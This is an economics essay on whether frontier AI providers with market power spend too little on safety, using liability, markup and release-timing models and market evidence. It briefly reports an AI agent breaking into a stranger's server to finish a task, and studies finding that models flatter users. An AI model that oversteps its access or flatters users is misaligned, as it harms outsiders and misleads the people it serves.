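# Do frontier AI firms with market power provide enough safety?

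## The question and the economics needed to follow it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Individuals mostly pay by subscription, and businesses by the amount of text the model processes. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is a provider. A business that builds its own product on the model, such as a travel agency with a booking chatbot, is a downstream firm.

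Providers choose both their prices and how much to spend on safety. Safety here means reducing the expected harm from a model, whoever bears it, where expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Economics can at least make precise the question of whether providers spend less on safety than would be best for society, because economists have for half a century studied firms that choose both price and quality.

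### One more week of testing

A provider that has just finished training a model must still decide how many weeks to test and repair it before selling it, and what price to charge. Testers may find that the model helps with cyberattacks or gives dangerous medical advice, and engineers can then retrain it or add safeguards.

Another week of testing costs the provider a week of sales, and some customers for good if a rival releases first. Buyers and downstream firms wait a week longer, but they get a model that fails less often, and the provider faces fewer lawsuits. People who have no dealings with the provider, such as the targets of fraud, gain from the lower risk and usually lose little from the wait. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, weighs a similar trade-off for models that help attackers as well as defenders. Longer preparation leaves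 more time to work while attackers have no access, but the harm from delaying everyone else's access can justify a shorter period. More testing is therefore worthwhile only up to a point, and the dispute is over where that point lies and whether the provider stops short of it.

### Demand, cost and the markup rule

As an invented example, suppose the provider sells access by the week. The buyer who values it most would pay $100, and willingness to pay falls by $1 with each additional 1,000 buyers. Demand is this relation between the price and the number of people who buy. Here, 40,000 people buy at a price of $60, and 80,000 buy at $20. Marginal cost, the cost of serving one more buyer, is $20 a week, mostly for computing.

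At $60 the provider earns $40 on each of 40,000 buyers, a profit of $1.6 million a week before fixed costs such as training. Buyers also gain consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. Buyers at this price value access at between $60 and $100. The average buyer values it at $80 and so gains $20, which makes $0.8 million a week across all 40,000. The marginal buyer, who would pay at most $60, gains nothing.

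The provider earns the most profit at $60. To attract another thousand buyers, it would have to cut the price to $59 for everyone. The new buyers would bring in $59,000, but the existing 40,000 would each pay a dollar less, so revenue would rise by only $19,000, while serving the new buyers would cost $20,000. Cutting the price from $61 to $60, by contrast, raises revenue by $21,000 for the same added cost, so the provider gains $1,000 from that cut.

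Economists write this reasoning as a general rule. The elasticity of demand is the percentage of sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent. A firm that maximises profit sets its price so that

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity of demand.

In the example, raising the $60 price by 1 per cent, or 60 cents, drives away 600 of the 40,000 buyers, which is 1.5 per cent of them. The elasticity is therefore 1.5, and the right-hand side is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. The left-hand side is $40 divided by $60, also two-thirds. If buyers could switch more easily and the elasticity at the chosen price were 5, the same provider would charge $25.

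Market power is the ability to charge more than marginal cost without losing all sales. Under the rule, a firm has less of it the more readily its buyers leave when it raises its price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities for language models just above one. An elasticity of 1.1 would imply that about 91 per cent of the price is markup. But the rule uses the response of one provider's own sales to its price once customers have had time to switch, which can be much larger than the short-run response.

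The high price not only moves money from buyers to the provider but also keeps some people from buying. In the example, another 40,000 people would pay more than the $20 it costs to serve them but less than the $60 price, so they go without. Their lost gains come to $0.8 million a week. A firm with market power therefore sells less than the efficient amount, which would include everyone whose benefit exceeds the cost of serving them. It doesn't lower the price to reach these people because it would have to lower it for everyone else too.

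A price of $20 would fix that but leave nothing to pay for training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Economists therefore often take some markup as given and look for the second-best optimum, the best outcome possible while the price stays high.

### Harm to outsiders and the social optimum

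External harm falls on people other than the provider and its buyers, and the provider does not pay for it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets someone create fake intimate images of another person. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the price or the provider's accounts.

The social optimum is the price, quality and safety that maximise total benefits minus all costs, including harm to outsiders. If each additional buyer in the example exposed outsiders to $10 of expected harm, the optimal price would be $30 instead of $20, because serving that buyer would cost society $30.

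A provider and the public can disagree about testing even when both can see all the figures. Suppose a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, so each week of testing is a week of lost sales. Also suppose that all the harm falls on outsiders, that the amount of harm does not depend on the number of buyers, and that buyers would pay no more for a better-tested model. The first week of testing prevents $8 million of expected harm, the second $4 million, and the third $2 million. The provider has to pay for a quarter of the harm it causes, and this fraction is called its liability share.

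With the price at $60, each week of delay for testing costs the provider $1.6 million and buyers $0.8 million. The first week saves the provider $2 million in expected damages, but the second would save it only $1 million, so it tests for only one week. Two weeks would be best for society, because the second week would prevent $4 million of harm at a total cost of $2.4 million, while a third would not be worth its cost.

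### Three yardsticks

"Too little safety" means too little compared with something, and economists compare with different things.

Joint profit is the sum of the profits of all the firms in an economic model. Comparing the firms' actual choices with those they would make if they decided together isolates the harm they do to one another by acting separately. With a single provider and no downstream firms, the provider's choice maximises joint profit by definition, regardless of how it affects everyone else.

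The surplus of buyers and sellers is those profits plus consumer surplus. It counts damages that a firm pays as a cost but leaves out harm that no firm pays for.

Social welfare also includes the full harm to outsiders, before any compensation. Damages cancel out because they are a transfer from the firm to the victim.

The change in each of these from a further week of testing, in the example, is as follows (millions of dollars).

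| Week of testing | Harm prevented | Joint profit | Surplus of buyers and sellers | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +5.6 |
| Second | 4.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Third | 2.0 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.4 |

The provider's one-week delay maximizes joint profit. Buyers and sellers taken together would do best with no delay, because buyers lose by waiting and, on these assumptions, get nothing for it. Society would do best with a delay of two weeks.

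The same reversal appears in published models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that supplies several competing downstream firms, which can each add their own safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The firm benefits from gaining those customers, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move, so competition pushes safety investment above the level that maximises joint profit. However, lower costs also reduce prices, and no firm counts the resulting benefit to consumers.

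In one example, two downstream firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the provider's own investment is held at a low level, and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety training. If the level of safety under competition is set to 100, Tsoy's formulas give about 87 as the level that maximizes joint profit and about 115 as the level best for buyers and sellers. The firms therefore invest more than would maximize joint profit but less than would be best for buyers and sellers. With five firms and closer substitutes (0.8), the two levels are about 52 and 92, so the firms invest more than either benchmark. This doesn't show that there is too much safety for society, because the model leaves out catastrophes and, as Tsoy notes, this measure of surplus doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

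### Releasing now or testing first

Nobody knows beforehand whether a given model is dangerous, and a fixed schedule of harm prevented per week leaves out this uncertainty. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes it. In the paper, a provider can release a model at once, or test it for one period and release it in the next. A safe model earns the provider a profit of 1 in each period on the market and gives consumers a benefit C. An unsafe model causes harm D, of which the provider pays L, and the provider then withdraws it. Tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones.

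Suppose consumers gain half as much as the provider, as they did at the $60 price. Suppose also that the harm is 10 and the liability 2, that one model in four is unsafe, that tests catch four in five unsafe models, and that both periods count equally. The provider then gets 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 from immediate release and 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.65 from testing first, so it releases at once. Society gets 0.75 × 2 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 10 = −0.25 from immediate release and 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.625 from testing first, so the provider releases earlier than is best for society.

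It could also release too late. Choi and colleagues show that a single provider's decisions match society's when D/L = 1 + C. If C is one half, the provider should pay two-thirds of the harm, because it collects only two-thirds of the benefit and consumers get the rest. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious. In the weekly example, a provider with a liability share of two-thirds tests for two weeks, which is best for society, while one with full liability tests for three.

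I would not read this as a case for lenient liability, since firms may pay far less than two-thirds today.

Bengio and colleagues report that it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits AI, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The rule also takes the provider's profit as given, so it does not cover how the provider sets its price.

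### Possible causes of too little safety

Five different mechanisms could lead a provider to stop testing too soon.

- Market power can distort quality, because, as Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued, prices carry no information about how much quality is worth to the buyers who would have paid more than the price.
- External harm weakens the motive for care, since a provider that pays a quarter of the damage saves only a quarter of what its testing prevents.
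- Buyers' ignorance removes the reward for safety, because a provider can hardly charge more for precautions that its customers cannot see.
- Effects on downstream firms go partly unpaid, in that a safer model saves all of them money while the provider, in Tsoy's model, recovers only part of the saving through its fees.
- Rivalry can hurry a release when the first firm to sell keeps a larger share of the market, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that market structure affects how firms divide their effort between speed and safety.

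## How much market power frontier AI firms have

Spence's argument about quality applies only to a firm that can raise its price without losing all its customers. Scholars disagree about whether frontier AI providers can do this. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but those models resemble one another, and cheaper ones follow within months.

### Reasons to expect market power

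Because training a frontier model is expensive and answering each additional question is cheap, a provider's cost per user falls as it gains users, which favours large firms. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, add that the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a firm that has one can adapt it to enter another line of business at little cost. They expect a few firms to dominate the frontier and many to compete behind it.

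A leading firm's users may also strengthen its position. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a firm with a popular model collects more data from users, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Control of distribution could have a similar effect. Google and Microsoft can add a model to office software that companies already pay for. Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack* that the model then seems free to the customer, which makes it hard for a separate seller to compete on price.

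Much of a frontier AI firm's market power depends on whether its models are closed or open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, whereas a closed model is available only on its developer's terms. Demirer and colleagues found that cloud companies hosting another firm's closed model charge almost exactly what its developer charges, probably because their contracts require it. Prices for the same open-weight model vary widely between hosts. The developer of a closed model therefore controls its price wherever it is sold. Few new companies have started offering closed models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models, the number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April to December 2025. By December, there were 75 open-weight developers.

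### The natural-monopoly dispute

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving the whole market costs another $1 billion. One firm could do both for $2 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and split the customers would spend $3 billion between them.

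Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that the second firm can spend far less on training than the first. Capability grows slowly with computing power, so each gain requires a multiple of the previous computing budget. If one step forward takes ten times the computing power, a developer that stays one step behind spends a tenth as much. Better algorithms reduce the cost further over time. Goldstein and Salib say that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier.

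In the example, a follower that spent $50 million on training would raise the total cost only from $2 billion to $2.05 billion. One firm would still be slightly cheaper than two, so the formal condition for a natural monopoly would still hold. But the follower would need to recover only $50 million, and the threat of its entry limits what the leader can charge. How tight that limit is depends on how many buyers will accept a six-month-old model.

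Goldstein and Salib also doubt the feedback from user data. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For this, developers need well-built practice environments more than records of conversations. Narayanan and Kapur agree that the feedback has not yet appeared, because businesses have been reluctant to let developers train on their data. They warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start it.

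If rival models were interchangeable, the firms would have little market power. In what economists call Bertrand competition, sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of training. Narayanan and Kapur think the sale of model output fits the conditions for Bertrand competition unusually well, because the leading models perform alike, the firms have similar costs and customers can switch easily. They expect margins to shrink once the race to train better models slows.

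A firm could escape this pressure if its models sped up the development of their successors so much that rivals fell behind for good. Narayanan and Kapur consider this highly implausible. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock-market listing as a business plan based on such self-improvement. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. Fast followers have kept up so far, but this pattern is only a few years old and could break.

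### Shares, turnover and prices

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it. It also reports that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years.

Use of AI models on OpenRouter is concentrated among a few developers, but their shares change quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the largest developer handled 25 to 50 per cent of the text processed there in 2025, and the second largest 15 to 30 per cent. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent by the middle, and xAI took customers from both in late August with a cheap coding model. The ten most used models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them existed in February. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young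 software companies, so these are not shares of the whole market.

Antitrust authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all sellers. It is 10,000 for a single seller and 2,500 for four equal ones. Within programming, health and marketing, the index was between 3,000 and 5,000, about the level of two or three equal firms. In translation it approached 8,000, roughly the level of two developers with shares of 89 and 11 per cent. A dominant share evidently need not bring a high price, since translation customers paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter text), while customers working on search-engine optimisation paid $1.40.

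A single model loses its lead within months, but its developer can keep its customers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the leading OpenAI and Google models hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes that new models rarely take users from other developers. But its comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a release, so they would miss slower switching. Market shares could also shift quickly in a growing market, even if existing customers mostly stayed, if new customers chose other developers.

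Evidence is mixed on whether customers use several models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used more than one. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others used a single model for over 90 per cent of their usage. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so these figures are weak evidence about whether firms would change developers.

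The price of a given level of capability has fallen sharply. The same researchers estimate that the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. But buyers kept moving to better models, and the average price they paid barely fell. Developers of closed models seldom change a model's price after launch, and they often release a new version at the old version's price. They compete mainly by offering a better model for the same money. The fall in the price of old capabilities is therefore weak evidence of the markup on new ones.

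The price gap between closed and open-weight models is better evidence of the market power of closed-model firms as a group. Open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed models with the same score on a combined benchmark index. Yet their share of OpenRouter use rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to only 45 per cent in August, and was back at 25 per cent by December. Most customers preferred closed models despite paying several times as much. The index may miss real differences in quality, or customers may distrust the cheaper models or want better support. In each case, customers do not regard open-weight models as interchangeable with closed ones.

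This group has much less market power in less demanding work. In December 2025, when the best model scored more than 0.7 on the index, models that scored above about 0.6 handled only a tenth of the text on OpenRouter.

### What the demand estimates imply

Demirer and colleagues estimated how buyers respond to price from differences in price among hosts of the same open-weight model. These hosts rent out computing power and need not have trained a model themselves. The researchers related the amount of text processed to price, speed, the delay before an answer and maximum input length, using 32,539 observations that each covered one host, one model and one day.

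A comparison that ignored differences between models gave an elasticity of 0.55. This is too low, because better models cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Also allowing for daily changes in each model's popularity and for lasting differences between hosts raised it to 1.11.

Under the markup rule, an elasticity of 1.08 implies that 93 per cent of the price is markup, and 1.11 implies 90 per cent. At 0.55 the rule has no solution, because a seller that loses so few sales always gains by raising its price. The 1.11 estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.22, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 1.54. The upper end implies that 65 per cent of the price is markup, and at the lower end the rule again has no solution.

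These figures are a poor guide to the markups of OpenAI or Anthropic, since the sample contains no closed models. They are hard to believe even for the hosts. Some open-weight models have more than 20 hosts selling almost the same thing, and such sellers are unlikely to keep 90 cents of every dollar. The elasticities are probably too low because they are short-run estimates. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for some requests, partly by price, so customers' choices account for only part of the measured response.

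The demand facing all sellers together should be less elastic than the demand facing one host, because customers can switch hosts without giving up the service. If the elasticity for the market as a whole is below one, as the results suggest for the short run, the sellers could all gain by raising prices together, but competition among them prevents this.

Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on the markup of a closed-model firm. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue. These costs cover both developing models and serving customers. If no other cost rose with sales, the markup would be 45 per cent of the price if all of this spending went on serving customers, and about 73 per cent if only half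 did.

The table sets these figures beside one based on the price of open-weight models.

| Evidence | Assumption needed | Markup as share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1.11 among hosts | Closed-model firms face the same response to price | 90% |
| Open-weight models 87% cheaper | Open-weight prices equal serving cost, and closed models cost the same to serve | 87% |
| Anthropic's accounts | Half of computing cost goes on serving customers | 73% |
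| Anthropic's accounts | All computing cost goes on serving customers | 45% |

Each of these assumptions could be wrong. Closed models may cost more to serve than open-weight models with the same score, and Anthropic has other costs that rise with sales. A shortage of computing power can also raise prices without market power, because even a small competitive firm would charge more when customers want more than it can supply. Narayanan and Kapur expect the current shortage to be temporary.

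Anthropic may have market power despite its losses. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of which came from an accounting charge that grew with the company's valuation. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) reports a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, about 8 per cent of the quarter's $11.56 billion revenue. A firm can charge far more than its serving costs and still earn little, because it has to spend the difference on research and training.

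### Subscriptions and business customers

These demand estimates don't cover chat subscriptions. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and nothing more per question until they reach a usage limit, so the price affects whether people subscribe and which plan they choose. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes menus of token budgets from which heavy and light users pick the plan that suits them. The provider can charge heavy users more without knowing what they do with the model. This works only for a seller with some market power, unless the price differences merely reflect differences in cost.

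Subscribers may be less willing to switch than software developers. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested and OpenAI brought it back. Many of them had grown attached to its tone, which no benchmark measures. Low subscription prices do not rule out market power. Narayanan and Kapur describe current subscriptions as priced below cost, and a firm may accept losses now to gain customers it can charge more later.

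By contrast, *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to use. A business that only sends text to a model and receives an answer can switch providers easily, and routing software can do it automatically. Narayanan and Kapur list several reasons why switching becomes harder once the business has built its work around one provider's products.

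- Stored conversations, indexed documents and customised workflows build up around the model and are hard to move.
- Contracts that run for several years or require a minimum spend make leaving expensive.
- Employees learn one provider's tools and may lose the skill of working without them.
- An AI agent that works with every team learns things about the organisation that nobody has written down.

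Customer lock-in at frontier AI firms is largely a forecast. OpenAI's marketplace for customised chatbots did not lock customers in, and companies still keep much of their data in older systems from firms such as Salesforce and SAP. Big customers can also insist on terms that let them leave. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which gives them bargaining power.

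Customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much by September 2026, even after accounting for those who had left or cut back. They may be locked in, or they may have found more uses for the models. Many could also have left, with the growth in spending by those who stayed more than making up for the loss.

### AI as an input with two fees

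*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what happens to an economy when a seller of AI has market power over the businesses that use it. In the paper's main model, a country imports AI from a single foreign company, which charges each business an access fee to use AI at all and a usage fee for each unit the business produces with AI. The access fee resembles an annual platform charge, and the usage fee resembles a price per token.

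One sector adopts AI and stops employing unskilled workers, who move to the other sector, where their arrival lowers unskilled wages. Businesses that use AI pay two fees. The usage fee raises the cost of each unit they produce, which raises their prices. The access fee doesn't change the cost per unit, but it makes setting up a business more expensive, so consumers have fewer products to choose from. The money from both fees leaves the country.

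Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in a formula for the country's real income with AI, divided by its real income without it:

(m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀).

The cost of producing one unit is m₀ without AI and m₁ with AI, including the usage fee. The share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector is α, the domestic cost of setting up a business is F, and the access fee is φ. National income is Y₀ without AI and Y₁ with it, and σ measures how readily consumers substitute one product for another.

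Suppose α is one half, σ is 3, AI cuts unit costs by a fifth, and the access fee is a quarter of F. The first factor is 1.118, a gain of about 12 per cent from lower costs. The second is 0.946, a loss of about 5 per cent from reduced variety. Together they give a gain of 5.7 per cent if national income stays the same. If income falls by more than 5.4 per cent, because of fees paid abroad and lower wages for displaced workers, the country is worse off than without AI.

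An AI seller can't raise its fees without limit, because a business can always go back to employing people. If there is no access fee, a business that would spend $100 per unit without AI, and $40 per unit on skilled labour with it, will pay a usage fee of up to $60 per unit. If the access fee is a quarter of F, the highest usage fee it will pay falls to about $49. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of access and usage fees that a business will accept the adoption frontier, and they find that a monopolist typically sets its fees on it.

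Capping one fee therefore may not help. If a regulator limited the usage fee to $30 and wages did not change, the seller could raise the access fee to slightly more than F before businesses gave up AI. The model leaves out rival sellers, who would hold both fees below the frontier, so it describes the effects of a monopoly but is not evidence that one exists. It also shows why token prices alone can understate a provider's market power. If providers add fixed charges as they move into business applications, the price per token could fall while customers paid more in total.

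### The degree of market power

The evidence indicates that frontier AI firms have considerable market power, but not a monopoly. The leading firms probably charge well above the cost of serving a customer, plausibly with a markup of around half the price or more. Some of that markup may come from the shortage of computing power. The market power a firm gets from any one model lasts only a few months, but the firm can carry much of it over to its next model. Closed-model firms have more market power as a group than any one of them has alone, as long as customers remain willing to pay several times the price of open-weight models.

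Spence's argument applies to any firm that would keep many of its customers after raising its price, even if the firm is not a monopoly. Frontier providers appear to meet that condition. The case that they do is weakest for simple metered tasks that an open-weight model can do, and it may become strongest in business applications that are costly to replace.

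## How safety differs from the quality buyers pay for

A firm with market power improves its product when the improvement brings in more revenue than it costs. Customers want accurate answers, so a provider has a commercial reason to work on accuracy. But refusing to help a fraudster protects people who buy nothing from the provider, and customers get a worse product when the model mistakes their harmless requests for fraud. So Spence's argument about quality applies to some kinds of safety but not others.

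### Who suffers the harm

A model can harm the buyer, other users or outsiders. The buyer is the subscriber or downstream firm that pays the provider. Other users are the provider's other customers and the people who use products that downstream firms build on its models. Outsiders use neither the models nor those products. Most kinds of failure can harm people in all three groups.

| Failure | Buyer | Other users | Outsiders |
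|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Acts on wrong tax advice | Get wrong advice from a downstream firm's chatbot | A patient whose doctor trusted the answer |
| Leaks of data | Loses trade secrets | Lose the privacy of their conversations | A client whose lawyer uploaded the case files |
| Flattery of the user | Makes a worse decision | Make worse decisions with a companion app | The other party to a quarrel |
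| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Gains, if the buyer is the attacker | May be among the targets | Make up most of the targets |
| Agents that enter other people's systems | May face claims or bad publicity | May lose data on shared servers | The owners of the systems |

Buyers have a reason to care about harm to others when it also harms them. A law firm whose client's files leak may lose the client and face a claim for damages, so it will pay for confidentiality even though the secrets are not its own. A doctor has a similar reason to want accurate answers. Witnesses named in the leaked files are in a weaker position because, unlike the client, they cannot take their business elsewhere.

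Safety differs most from what the buyer wants when the buyer asks for help with an attack, because that help harms others. The same answer can help a company test its own defences, so a provider that refuses attackers will also turn away some defenders. Agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can also harm others while satisfying their users. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server to finish a job, as happened in 2026, may deliver what its user asked for. The user then has little reason to complain unless the intrusion comes to light.

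Flattery is hard to place for a different reason. The user is usually the main victim, but also enjoys it.

### Safeguards that protect several groups

Work that customers pay for may also protect outsiders at no extra cost. For example, requiring an agent to ask permission before it uses a password or contacts an outside computer can stop it from deleting the buyer's files, exposing another customer's data or entering a stranger's network. Customers would also want to stop an agent from spending their computing budget on tasks nobody assigned, and the same behaviour could be an early sign of a model that is dangerous to everyone.

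This overlap has limits. Suppose a basic version of the check costs the provider $1 million. It prevents $3 million of accidents to customers, who pay $3 million more for the product as a result, and $4 million of harm to outsiders. A strict version costs another $2 million. It prevents another $1 million of accidents to customers, who again pay that much more, and another $3 million of harm to outsiders.

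A provider with a liability share of a quarter adopts the basic version and rejects the strict one, because the strict version costs $2 million more but would bring in only $1 million of revenue and save $0.75 million in damages. The strict version would still benefit society, because the extra $2 million prevents $4 million of harm.

The provider would have chosen the basic version even if it paid no damages, so outsiders got their first $4 million of protection as a by-product. A long list of safeguards that help outsiders is therefore weak evidence that a provider takes outsiders into account. To find out, one would have to check whether customers would pay for the next safeguard it could add.

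### Safeguards that buyers want, ignore or dislike

Buyers will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, keeps their information confidential and does not delete their files. They may be indifferent to a safeguard that works in the background and protects only strangers. They will pay less if a safeguard inconveniences them, for example by making the model refuse a legitimate request, delaying a new version by months, or restricting a feature to customers who prove their identity.

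Buyers are likely to be indifferent to safety even when the harm could reach them. If a safeguard lowered the expected losses from a worldwide catastrophe by $8 billion, spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person would gain a dollar. But one customer's choice of provider hardly affects whether the provider adopts the safeguard, so even that dollar is no reason to pay more. An altruistic customer would count everyone's gain, but would have just as much reason to reward a provider for publishing safety research that its rivals could use.

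The weekly-access example, with 40,000 buyers at $60, shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $400,000 a week of expected harm to outsiders, however many people buy, and the provider's liability share is again a quarter. The table shows the most it would be worth spending each week to run the safeguard, depending on how it changes what every buyer is willing to pay.

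| Change in each buyer's willingness to pay | Provider's new price | Worth to the provider | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 more | $62.50 | $306,000 | $709,000 |
| No change | $60.00 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $5 less | $57.50 | −$94,000 | $109,000 |

In the last row, the provider sells to 37,500 people at $57.50. Its profit falls by $194,000, of which it recovers $100,000 in lower damages, and buyers lose $97,000 of consumer surplus. Outsiders gain $400,000, which exceeds the combined loss of $291,000, so the safeguard would benefit society overall. But the provider would reject it, even if it cost nothing to run, unless its liability share exceeded 48 per cent.

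Refusals affect some buyers more than others. Most subscribers never ask about computer break-ins, while a security researcher may find a cautious model useless. A provider can reduce this conflict by making the safeguard more precise, so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests. Customers will pay for that precision because it gives them more access, rather than for the protection the safeguard provides.

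### Dafoe's definition and an objection

Safety and performance are hard to separate, because a model that fails less often is both safer and more useful. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has therefore suggested using the word "safety" only for the neglected part that doesn't contribute to performance and so doesn't help a developer compete. He means danger to the developer and perhaps to the world, not to a consumer choosing a product.

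Some economic models make a similar distinction. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers split their spending between performance, which determines how well they compete, and safety, which determines the probability of a disaster. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also treats safety and performance as two attributes of the technology. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the developer of a general-purpose model, the specialists who adapt it, or both.

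A critic of Dafoe's view of competition replied that rivalry often improves safety, since parents pay more for safer baby products and carmakers advertise crash protection. The critic argued that competition would not reduce safety undesirably if an unsafe AI system harmed only its developer and customers, and that the problem comes from harm to other people. When someone pointed out that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard, the critic answered that buyers had not wanted them, and said that only 2 per cent of Ford's customers had paid $27 for them when they were optional.

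Dafoe answered that the problem can arise without outsiders, because a competitor may knowingly accept more danger to itself to keep up with the others. He was describing contests between developers, while the critic was thinking mainly of customers choosing a product, so both can be right.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define safety. By Dafoe's definition, safety does not help a firm compete. That doesn't settle whether firms provide too little of it, since a provider might pay for safety because it fears lawsuits or because its staff fear a disaster. But by this definition, a safeguard stops counting as safety once customers start paying for it. If courts made customers liable for break-ins by their AI agents, customers would pay for agents that stay within bounds. Break-ins would become rarer, but the provider would count as spending less on safety and more on performance.

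The critic, too, stipulates something: that buyers who know the risks choose the right amount of safety for themselves. Under that stipulation, if 98 per cent of them decline seat belts, there is no shortage of seat belts. Many people would reject that conclusion, especially for products that appeal to a weakness in the buyer. The claim that competition supplies what buyers want also requires both that the product does not harm others and that buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one.

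Defining safety as any reduction in expected harm, whoever bears it, leaves open whether the market rewards safety. But this broad definition combines different kinds of harm. A provider could halve its error rate, do nothing about cyberattacks, and correctly claim to have become safer. Comparisons between providers are informative only if they also separate harms by who suffers them and by how much buyers will pay to prevent them.

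### Users' taste for flattery

If buyers always paid for their own protection, providers would have a commercial reason to remove every fault that hurts the user. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is a test of this assumption. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 11 models with those of people. The models approved of the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did, and took the user's side in 51 per cent of disputes in which members of an online forum had agreed that the user was in the wrong.

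Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. One of these also varied whether the reply had a warm or neutral tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of approval, in points on scales from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair covers apologising, trying to put things right and changing one's own behaviour.

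| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the answer | Likelihood of using it again | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the approving version more. It left them more convinced that they had been right, by about 25 per cent in the real quarrels and by 43 and 62 per cent in the imagined ones. When they wrote to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to make amends, and part of the harm fell on someone who had never used the chatbot.

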